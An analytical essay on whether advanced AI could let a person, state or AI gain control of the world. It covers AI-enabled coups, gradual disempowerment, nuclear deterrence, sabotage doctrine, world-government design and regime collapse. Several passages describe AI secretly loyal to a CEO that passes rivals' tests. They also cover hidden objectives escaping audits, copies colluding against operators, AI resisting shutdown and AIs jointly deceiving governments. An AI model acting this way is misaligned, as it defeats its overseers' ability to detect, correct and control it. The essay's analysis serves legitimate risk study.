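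Large projects have needed many willing people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a small group could carry out a project on that scale without persuading anyone else that it was a good idea.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what this could mean for governments. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development. If AI became as efficient as the human brain, they estimate, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-level workers by 2030. The range is so wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Their report identifies three risk factors:

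| Risk factor | What changes | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to institutional leaders | AI soldiers and officials obey a president or chief executive when people might refuse | AI that follows the law; no single person in command of enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalties | AI appears to serve an institution but works for someone else | Independent audits of models and their training; security rules that bind even senior executives |
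| Exclusive access | A few people have much better AI than everyone else | Sharing capabilities with several trusted bodies; disclosing what the AI can do and who uses it |

AI systems could become loyal to leaders without a conspiracy. In one of the report's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. It is also hard to define what obeying the law means, since a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires, for example in a constitutional crisis.

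The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a milder case of the same problem. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude worked somewhat like an official's refusal, and the Pentagon responded by finding other suppliers. An AI system's refusal can restrain a government only if the government can't easily replace that system with a more obedient one.

Davidson and his co-authors consider company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties, especially once AI does most of a company's research and few employees can see what is happening. In 2025 the deceptive behaviour that developers could train into models was still basic and easy to discover. Davidson's report cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. Auditors who could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model didn't. Outside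 auditors may therefore need far more access than companies usually give them.

A leader who was already powerful could remove many of the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a leader alone couldn't remove some of them, such as technical limits that a supplier enforces. They add that people often consider seizing power only when an opportunity appears. They also recommend that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers and avoid putting all frontier development into one project unless other risks make that necessary.

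These safeguards reduce some of the efficiency that Dai describes, because using several suppliers, separate teams and independent auditors brings back the negotiation and monitoring that a workforce of identical copies would eliminate. The loss may be small compared with the gains from AI, but a government in an arms race could still decide that it can't accept the delay.

80,000 Hours notes that stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official. Publicity about the danger could also encourage people to grab power before someone else does. But fear of misaligned AI might deter them, since an AI that helped overthrow a government might then turn on the people it helped.

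A coup in one country would leave other states in place, so it would not create a singleton, but it could remove people who might have stopped that country from trying to dominate those states. Davidson's route to outgrowing the world, for instance, requires a leading country to forbid sales that would make its citizens richer. A ruler who no longer needed those citizens could impose such a ban more easily.

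### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI replaces workers, people earn less and make fewer economic decisions. AI systems produce more of the culture that shapes people's opinions. Governments rely less on citizens' work and taxes, so they have less reason to listen to them. Each change can reinforce the others, even if every AI system does roughly what its developer intended.

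In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare the economic incentives of a government funded by AI companies to those of one funded by oil. Most governments gain from educating their people, because educated people produce more and pay more tax. An oil-funded government has less reason to build schools. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards the Saudi pattern as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

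Drago and Laine's examples show that the outcome isn't automatic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that credible threats of revolt push autocrats to provide welfare. Norway, which has also shared its oil wealth widely, was a stable democracy with an effective civil service before it found oil.

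AI could weaken the threat of revolt if machines did the work of soldiers and police, and strikes would lose their force if nobody needed the strikers. This makes the comparison with oil states more worrying, because those states still need some workers and human soldiers. But one reader of the essays doubted that AI would produce steady income as oil does, since competitors constantly build better or cheaper systems. If competition kept AI developers' profits low, the gains could go to customers or to the owners of chips, land and factories, and people with only their labour to sell might still lose out.

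Davidson makes a broader objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If people stop earning wages but still own the companies, the income goes to human owners, who can use AI to invest it, and governments can tax it. Most people might become powerless, but some would keep a great deal of power. He thinks the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small human elite in charge. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could all lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

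Kulveit replied that someone can keep formal ownership of something while losing real control of it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over it. Another participant pointed out that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's forces beat Charles I in a civil war and executed him, and his son James II fled a revolution. This history supports Kulveit's distinction between formal and real power, but it's a poor example of rulers losing power without anyone noticing.

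The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this sort of conflict. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it, although people interpret what is happening, organise and resist, sometimes before the technology arrives. Just as customers' fear can cause a run that ruins a sound bank, he says, anticipation of powerful AI could itself cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". The data centre industry's defeats in the November 2026 ballots suggest that people do push back, but they don't show that resistance would be strong enough or would continue once AI had taken over much of the work.

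The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats radical concentration of the economy and the breakdown of democratic institutions as a *tail risk*, an unlikely but very damaging outcome. That seems reasonable for the most extreme versions. Even those might leave several powerful states, each with its own elite, so they better explain how people could lose control of their governments than how one government could control the world.

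### How an organisation of copies could break down

An organisation with no human staff would have weaknesses that ordinary organisations lack. If each of 100 human guards independently has a 1% chance of falling for a certain trick, the chance that all of them fall for it is practically zero. If the guards are identical AI systems and there is a 1% chance that the model has the relevant flaw, there is a 1% chance that every guard fails at once. Testing can reduce that chance, and one repair can fix every copy, but an enemy who discovers the flaw first can exploit it in every copy.

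Outsiders may also find AI systems easier to deceive than people. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems often know less about their situation, and that someone can give them false information about recent events. If one model had replaced thousands of officials, a rival could mislead that model instead of having to bribe thousands of people.

Copies don't necessarily share a goal. If each copy wants its own project to succeed, two copies with identical weights can compete for the same chips, as two ambitious managers would. Different instructions, memories and further training could make their goals differ more. Dai's argument requires copies that want the same outcome in the world, which is much harder to train than a similar personality.

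If alignment fails, good coordination among AI workers makes matters worse for the leader. Misaligned copies with one ambition could cooperate, while disloyal human officials with different ambitions might obstruct one another. The attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents that Amodei described is an early sign that AI systems can work together against their operators' wishes.

Even if an organisation's AI copies obeyed perfectly, the people at the top could still quarrel. A company's board may dismiss its chief executive, or two ministers may claim to speak for a sick president. An AI workforce loyal to an office would then have to decide who holds it. If the workforce is loyal to a person instead, that person's allies may worry because their leader no longer needs them, and they might try to change the AI's instructions before it replaces them. Automation therefore reduces the number of people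 who can divide an organisation, but each of them may control much more.

### Could separate AI systems act as one?

Dai had earlier suggested that AI systems with *different* goals might cooperate much more easily than people do, by merging their goals. Suppose one system tries to maximise U₁ and another U₂, where each U is a numerical score for how good an outcome is. Instead of fighting, they could jointly build a successor that maximises

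wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the first system's goal receives. A stronger system would demand a larger weight. Both would gain if the war they avoided would have destroyed more than either gave up in the deal.

A merger of this kind might solve the commitment problem Fearon described. If two rival states handed their forces to such a successor, the state growing stronger would have no army of its own if it later wanted to break its promise.

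For the idea to work, each side must be able to check the successor's real goals and confirm that the other side hasn't kept forces in reserve. Today's AI models don't have goals written as formulas that could be added together, and auditors still struggle to find hidden objectives. The systems would also have to agree on w. Many values of w might leave both better off than a war would, and each side could try to get a larger share by committing first to an extreme demand. More intelligent negotiators might find a fair settlement faster, or they might become better at making threats.

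If separate systems overcame these problems, they could form a single agency even if none had a decisive lead. *AGIs as collectives* makes a related point that chimpanzees lost out to a large group of humans who learned from one another, and that no single human was clever enough to take over the world. AI systems that worked for different governments could use such a bargain to enforce a treaty their governments had agreed to. They could also cooperate against those governments, as Cotra fears, and a balance between rival AI powers would then protect people much less than it appeared to.

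## What stands between an advantage and control of the world

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it never turned that lead into control of the world. A company or state with a large lead in AI would face several of the same obstacles, as well as rivals that have nuclear weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs was weaker than most people knew. The United States had 9 bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 the year after that. It stored them in pieces, and a crew of about 40 needed two days to assemble one. Only a few dozen bombers could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity.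 It did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, or the bombing to stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

The US government tried to put nuclear technology under permanent control without a war. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first. It also had little reason to trust a body in which America's friends would have most of the votes, and it was already building its own bomb. The plan stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. If the plan had succeeded, the new authority would have met only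 part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It could have kept everyone else from building the most powerful weapons, but it would not have controlled taxes or territory.

Others wanted to use the lead before it ran out. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell's call for preventive strikes. Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and he hoped the threat would be enough. President Truman never adopted the idea, and his officials thought they had more time than they did. On 20 September 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier.

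### How much of this carries over to AI

A superintelligent AI would not automatically have an army. It might design excellent weapons, but factories would have to build them, just as American plants had to produce plutonium before the country had more than a handful of bombs. This obstacle is probably smaller for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, since a developer with enough chips can copy an AI in minutes, and some weapons, such as cyberattacks, need no factory.

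Rivals can also do more damage in retaliation today. In 1948 the Soviet Union could respond to an attack only by invading America's allies, but Russia and China can now destroy American cities.

The United States misjudged the Soviet programme by nearly four years, and a leading AI developer may know just as little about the models its rivals keep private. That uncertainty could lead the developer to wait until its advantage has gone, as the Americans did, or to act too early against a rival that is further behind than it feared.

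An AI leader would have two advantages that the United States lacked when it alone had atomic bombs. First, AI could help its developers build better AI, whereas atomic bombs did not help physicists design better bombs. Second, an AI leader might be able to spy on, persuade or disarm its opponents with few deaths. Bombs could only destroy, so using the American monopoly meant killing millions of people, and a less deadly option would remove much of the moral reluctance that held the Americans back.

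### A company faces its own government first

No company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours, and no AI developer has an army. A developer's government can monitor it, regulate it, restrict its exports or take it over. The US government took control of the country's railways in December 1917 for the war effort. Courts can limit this power, though. When Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months.

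So far, Washington has asked much less of AI companies. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can punish a breach. The government has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

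Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
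- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Evaluators inside the companies would probably do the most to prevent a secret bid for power. A rule about releases does little to restrain a company that uses its best model only internally. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers before then.

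State laws are closer to taking effect, but their penalties are small. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic took in that much revenue every 18 minutes in the spring of 2026.

### How oversight could arrive too late

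In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* described how a chief executive might get past a government that had all the powers it needed. In this fictional scenario, AI already does most of the research at the leading company, so few people would notice if someone tampered with it. The chief executive proceeds as follows:

1. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. He asks it how to make the company's AI secretly loyal to him.
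2. He pretends to be investigating spies, and persuades a few compliant employees to give him the access he lacks. He then switches off some of the monitoring.
3. Copies of his private model retrain the company's AI on altered data. The next model appears to follow the company's rules but serves him.
4. The president sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access. By then the AI is already loyal to him, and it trains its successor to be loyal too.
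5. The AI persuades the government to combine all American compute in one project for the sake of the race with China. Rival companies demand to test the AI, but it recognises their tests and passes.

Government intervention makes the chief executive more powerful in this story, because it removes his American competitors. His AI put hidden flaws in the autonomous weapons that the armed forces bought, but he never needs to fight the military. He ends up as the power behind a president who has little real authority.

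The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that the company's head wants to take over. The scenario acknowledges that the first two assumptions are in tension, since a developer who can't tell what an AI wants will have trouble knowing whether its training worked. It also argues that a suitably concerned government could prevent such a plot, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. The government would need to monitor everyone at the company, including the chief executive, before AI became able to hide its goals.

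A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that manipulating social media and political advice would achieve as much as the piece suggests. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that it would multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by at most ten, for example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, is less confident that people would see the danger in time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said her main worry is that people may no longer understand what is happening, either because technology changes too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse them. That could keep them from uniting against extreme concentration of power, even though, she said, nobody wants it. She expects AI-powered organisations to rely less on robot armies than on turning the public against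 their opponents and making deals with other powerful groups, and each deal might look like ordinary politics.

A government that did notice could still take over the company. This would stop the chief executive, but it would give the company's lead to a president or security agency that also had an army.

### What AI would have to do to nuclear deterrence

A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to do terrible damage in return. The major nuclear powers therefore hide missiles in submarines, move them around on trucks or keep them in hardened silos. An attacker would have to stop nearly all of them at once.

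Russia has about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of them and missile defences stopped 90% of the rest, eight or nine would still arrive, enough to kill millions of people. Even if the attack and the defences were each 99% effective, there would be about a one in six chance that at least one warhead got through. This estimate assumes that each warhead's chance of getting through is independent of the others. But a single flaw in the defences could let many through together, and the attacker could not test the whole system in advance.

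Smaller arsenals would lose their deterrent value sooner. With 95% and 90% effectiveness, a state with 50 warheads would have only about a 22% chance of landing at least one. AI might therefore let its holder overcome North Korea's deterrent long before Russia's.

*Superintelligence Strategy* considers how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, or track mobile launchers from satellite images. Better missile defences could stop the weapons that survived a first strike. Cyberattacks might prevent a government from giving the order to fire. The leader in AI would probably need several of these methods to work at once, since a rival that lost its submarines would still have its launchers.

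Rivals would also respond. They could build decoys and more warheads, or prepare to fire as soon as they detected an attack, which would make an accidental war more likely. They could also use their own AI, even if it was somewhat less capable, to look for weaknesses in the leader's plan. With today's industry, sensors across whole oceans and thousands of interceptors would take years to build, and rivals would see at least some of the construction. A software lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to defeat a large nuclear arsenal, unless cyberattacks alone could do it or AI had already made industry much faster.

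A state that could not overcome nuclear weapons might still achieve what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "subnuclear dominance", the ability to win every contest short of nuclear war. It could disrupt a rival's economy with cyberattacks or defeat its forces abroad, as long as the rival did not think its survival was at stake. That would be an enormous advantage, but the rival could still refuse any demand it considered worse than nuclear war. It would lose even that ability if the state gained a "strategic monopoly", the paper's term for something close to decisive strategic advantage.

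### Deterrence by sabotage

If AI might eventually defeat nuclear deterrence, rivals have reason to act before it can. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives the reasoning:

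1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control of it.
2. If it keeps control, it could undermine its rivals' security.
3. If it loses control, the AI could endanger every state.
4. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.
5. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start the project.

Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, and that the great powers can therefore already threaten each other's projects, whether or not they have made this a policy.

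AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that a state has to know what its rival is doing to carry out such a threat. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos from space. Satellites can find a large data centre too, but they can't show whether it is serving chatbot users or automating AI research. They also can't detect a better algorithm. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

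The comparison with nuclear deterrence has another weakness. Under mutual assured destruction, a state fires only after the other side has fired, and both know when that has happened. MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, because of something its rival has not yet done. The rival may see the sabotage as an act of war and retaliate, and if the state fears retaliation enough, its threat to sabotage isn't credible.

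Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and Iraq responded by secretly expanding its nuclear work. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. An AI project might recover faster, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. The project would still need replacement chips, so sabotage might work best against a country that was already short of them. The United States has far more chips than China, which would make American projects harder to stop.

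States might resort to sabotage on weaker evidence than they would need for war, because they would lose less by it. In the example based on Patell and Guest's model, a rival would start a preventive war only if it saw more than a 40% chance of being trampled. If it expected to lose only a quarter as much from sabotage as from that war, the threshold would fall to 10%. Rivals would then be more likely to resist a bid for dominance, but a nervous rival would also be more likely to sabotage an ordinary AI project it misunderstood.

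In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of AI deterrence. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that the right measures could make the resulting threats more stable. Their argument gives good reason to expect sabotage, but weaker reason to expect that sabotage would succeed or that it would not lead to war. Much depends on whether states could agree beforehand which projects were dangerous and let each other check.

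The plan proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would make such checks easier. Countries would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders, and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Publishing the research would reduce the danger of a hidden breakthrough, though a state could still run a secret project. It would also require the leading country to give up its lead, as the Baruch Plan did, and countries could again disagree about the order of concessions.

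### When an AI project becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, explains how, if these obstacles fail, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it.

Somebody has to decide what the AGI should do when its instructions are unclear, and who may change those instructions. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI is aligned, the board then controls both the AGI and the systems the AGI builds. A large enough intelligence explosion would soon turn the AGI into superintelligence, and the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone stopped it. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed, or keep others from building their own superintelligence. The project would then decide whether to give any power away, for example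 by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders.

Forethought does not say how likely this is. The likelihood depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project relies on outsiders. The evidence so far does not settle any of these. METR found faster progress at one company, but that company still rents its chips and competes with several others.

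Whether an advantage leads to control of the world also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with much more force and can step in once the company looks dangerous. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could still threaten it with war, or refuse to supply parts of the chipmaking chain, unless it gave them the model weights. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure and would have fewer potential enemies.

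The note then asks what design would be best if the project might end up governing the world:

| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Governments lead the project | A company's AI might obey its chief executive or its largest shareholders, and democratic government is the best tested way to control political power |
| Several governments share control | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it |
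| The members are democracies | The United States would be unlikely to accept global democratic control, and many people elsewhere favour authoritarian rule |
| The first arrangement is temporary | People could design a better one later, with help from AI |
| Each country has a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries do not have disproportionate power | Equal votes per person would let a country gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens |
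| Outsiders receive large benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty | Otherwise they might steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack |

On the third point, Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was 31%. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people is a much bigger gain than moving from that coalition to all 8 billion. That may be true of the variety of views represented, but people outside the coalition would still have no vote in the government that ruled them.

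Some of the recommendations work against each other. A coalition is less likely than a single government to become a dictatorship, but if it controls the whole chip supply chain, outsiders have less power to stop it. The design that makes a world government safer therefore also makes one easier to create. Fixed votes are also a problem, because a country would keep its old share even if its population grew tenfold. Temporary rules help only if members can still enforce the promise to renegotiate them once the project is more powerful than any member.

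Forethought makes these recommendations tentatively. It argues only that taking the possibility of a world government seriously makes them more desirable, and leaves open whether they are desirable overall.

### What the forecasts mean

A few people have estimated the chance that someone gets past all these obstacles. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both will happen, this estimate adds about 11.5 percentage points to the total chance of that outcome.

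More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and can stop it. This agrees with Forethought's note on world government, but Forethought also produced these estimates.

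The figures are personal judgements that combine direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. The model makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but small changes in its inputs can change the result a lot. If a route needs four steps and each has a 60% chance of success, the route has a 13% chance. At 70% for each step, it has a 24% chance. Nobody has data that could distinguish 60% from 70% for steps like these, because nothing similar has happened before.

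Members of the AI Futures Project estimated a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, given that AI itself does not take over. The chance would be higher if it included takeovers by a small group. The 8% figure falls inside their range, but that tenfold range would include most reasonable guesses. The teams also share ideas, since the AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's report on coups and thanked its authors for comments.

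Neither forecast is specifically about a singleton. Two dictators who divided the world between them would meet the threshold of fewer than 25 people, but they would not form a singleton because each could still threaten the other. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, China keeps a weaker superintelligence and bargains over spheres of influence. A democratic world government would be a singleton but would not count toward either forecast.

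Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a larger survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave the centralisation of power more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. But "catastrophe" covered harms ranging from the loss of more than $100 billion to the global collapse of democracy, so an expert could have given a high figure without expecting anyone to control the world. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

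The estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for judging the total. Based on them, people who have studied the question closely seem to worry more about presidents and autocrats than about companies acting alone. That view could change if a company's lead grew too fast for its government to keep up.

### When the AI holds the advantage

These forecasts leave out the possibility that the AI itself takes over. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the views of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during testing. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high scores may act alike until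 the second finds a way to get high scores without helping.

A superintelligence with almost any ambitious goal would have a reason to try to form a singleton, because forming one would give it more resources to pursue that goal and help it stop people from switching it off or building a rival superintelligence with different goals. This argument is weaker for an AI that cares only about a narrow task or that accepts correction, and researchers disagree about how likely developers are to build such an AI.

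Davidson and colleagues point out that a takeover by AI and a takeover by a small group would proceed in much the same way. In both cases a superhuman AI seizes power, and the difference is whom it serves. They suggest that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the leading AI country first, and a misaligned AI could do the same.

An AI trying to take power would have some advantages over a human conspirator. It would not need a small circle of accomplices if its copies shared its goal, and it could benefit from people's efforts to take power for themselves. In the scenario about the chief executive, neither he nor anyone outside could be sure whether the AI served him or was only pretending to. The AI Futures Project hopes this uncertainty will deter people from secretly training AI to be loyal to them.

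An AI trying to take control would also have weaknesses. It would depend on data centres and power stations that people could shut down or bomb, at least until it had robots to defend and repair them. Its developer might replace it with a new model within months, which could force it to act before it was ready or to cooperate with a successor whose goals it could not control. Ordinary nuclear deterrence might affect it less than it affects a state, since it would have no citizens to protect, but it could not ignore a threat to the machines it ran on.

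An AI might avoid open conflict with governments by working through them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In one, the United States and China race ahead, and each comes to rely on a misaligned AI for military advice. The two AIs arrange a peace treaty and jointly design a new system to enforce it. Both governments believe this system will serve them, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. This resembles the merger that Dai described, and it produces a singleton even though neither country had a decisive advantage over the other. In the other ending, the US government slows down and a small committee gains control of aligned AI, so power is still extremely concentrated.

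Christiano, who expects progress to be continuous, now puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year, and near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). These are again personal estimates, and he hopes to encourage the steps that the second assumes won't be taken. But they show that a person can expect gradual progress without expecting a safe outcome.

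Even a complete loss of human control would not necessarily create a singleton. After the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, many AI systems might compete with one another, with none able to subdue the rest and take sole control.

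## What could keep a singleton in place, and what could end it

No past empire has kept its power permanently. A singleton would face some of the same dangers, but it would have no foreign rivals, and AI systems that do not age might run it. How long it lasted would depend on which causes of past collapses AI removed.

### How governments and empires have ended

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) traces more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other territories between 1789 and 2016. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine who governs and how they stay in power, so an ordinary election defeat doesn't end one. Regimes most often ended through coups or through changes guided by their own rulers, as when a dictatorship liberalises or an elected president seizes extra powers. Poverty and weak growth made a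 breakdown more likely, and poverty was strongly linked to popular uprisings.

The greatest danger to dictators has usually come from insiders. Coups account for more than half of the roughly 145 times that a leader lost power irregularly between 1945 and 2015, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

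Empires have also broken up by losing their outlying territories. The Western Roman Empire lost provinces in the fifth century, and with them the taxes that paid for its armies. Britain gave up most of its colonies after the Second World War, when war debts strained its finances and independence movements made the colonies harder to hold.

### Caplan on succession and outside examples

In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the most oppressive governments of the twentieth century had to fall, or whether the world was lucky. He starts from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which a ruling group can lose power in only four ways: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or the rulers lose confidence in themselves.

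Caplan thinks the last of these mattered most in the Soviet Union and China. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions of their people had starved. Their successors changed course. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of hand, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany before a successor could change its course.

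Economic failure doesn't explain these changes well, since Communist rule was most secure when conditions were worst. This is an exception to the pattern Djuve and colleagues found across all kinds of regimes. Extreme repression can apparently keep a government in power through a famine that would bring down a less repressive government.

Caplan attributes much of totalitarian rulers' loss of faith to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials were the most likely to see for themselves that foreigners were richer and happier. A government could cut off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it couldn't borrow foreign ideas and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could easily remove it. A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling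 behind anyone. Orwell's world of three equally miserable superstates would be almost as secure.

Research on dictators' deaths seems at first to contradict Caplan. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other changes of leader, such as coups and revolts, the figures were 43% and 32%. When a ruler dies in office, the remaining elite usually has good reason to protect its privileges by uniting behind a successor.

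But by this measure, the Communist regimes also survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, even though they treated people differently afterwards. Small risks also add up over many successions. If a regime has a 76% chance of surviving each ruler's death, it has only about a 25% chance of surviving five.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. He raised this to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall. He admitted these were guesses, and he made them long before modern AI. He expected any world government to begin as a democracy and perhaps decay later, because he doubted that anyone could monopolise an AI breakthrough long enough to subdue everyone else.

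Isolation alone doesn't guarantee that a state stays united. A reader of Caplan's summary for Econlib (2005) suggested ancient Egypt as a state that lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure, but Egypt split into rival kingdoms several times during that period.

### Which causes AI might remove

Caplan expected better surveillance to do little to prolong totalitarian regimes, since they already controlled the public well. They needed a way to find secret sceptics in their own ranks, and he thought brain scans or genetic screening might eventually provide one. He also thought life extension for leaders could make succession rare. Advanced AI might bring all these technologies sooner, and it could also replace many of the people whose loyalty was in doubt.

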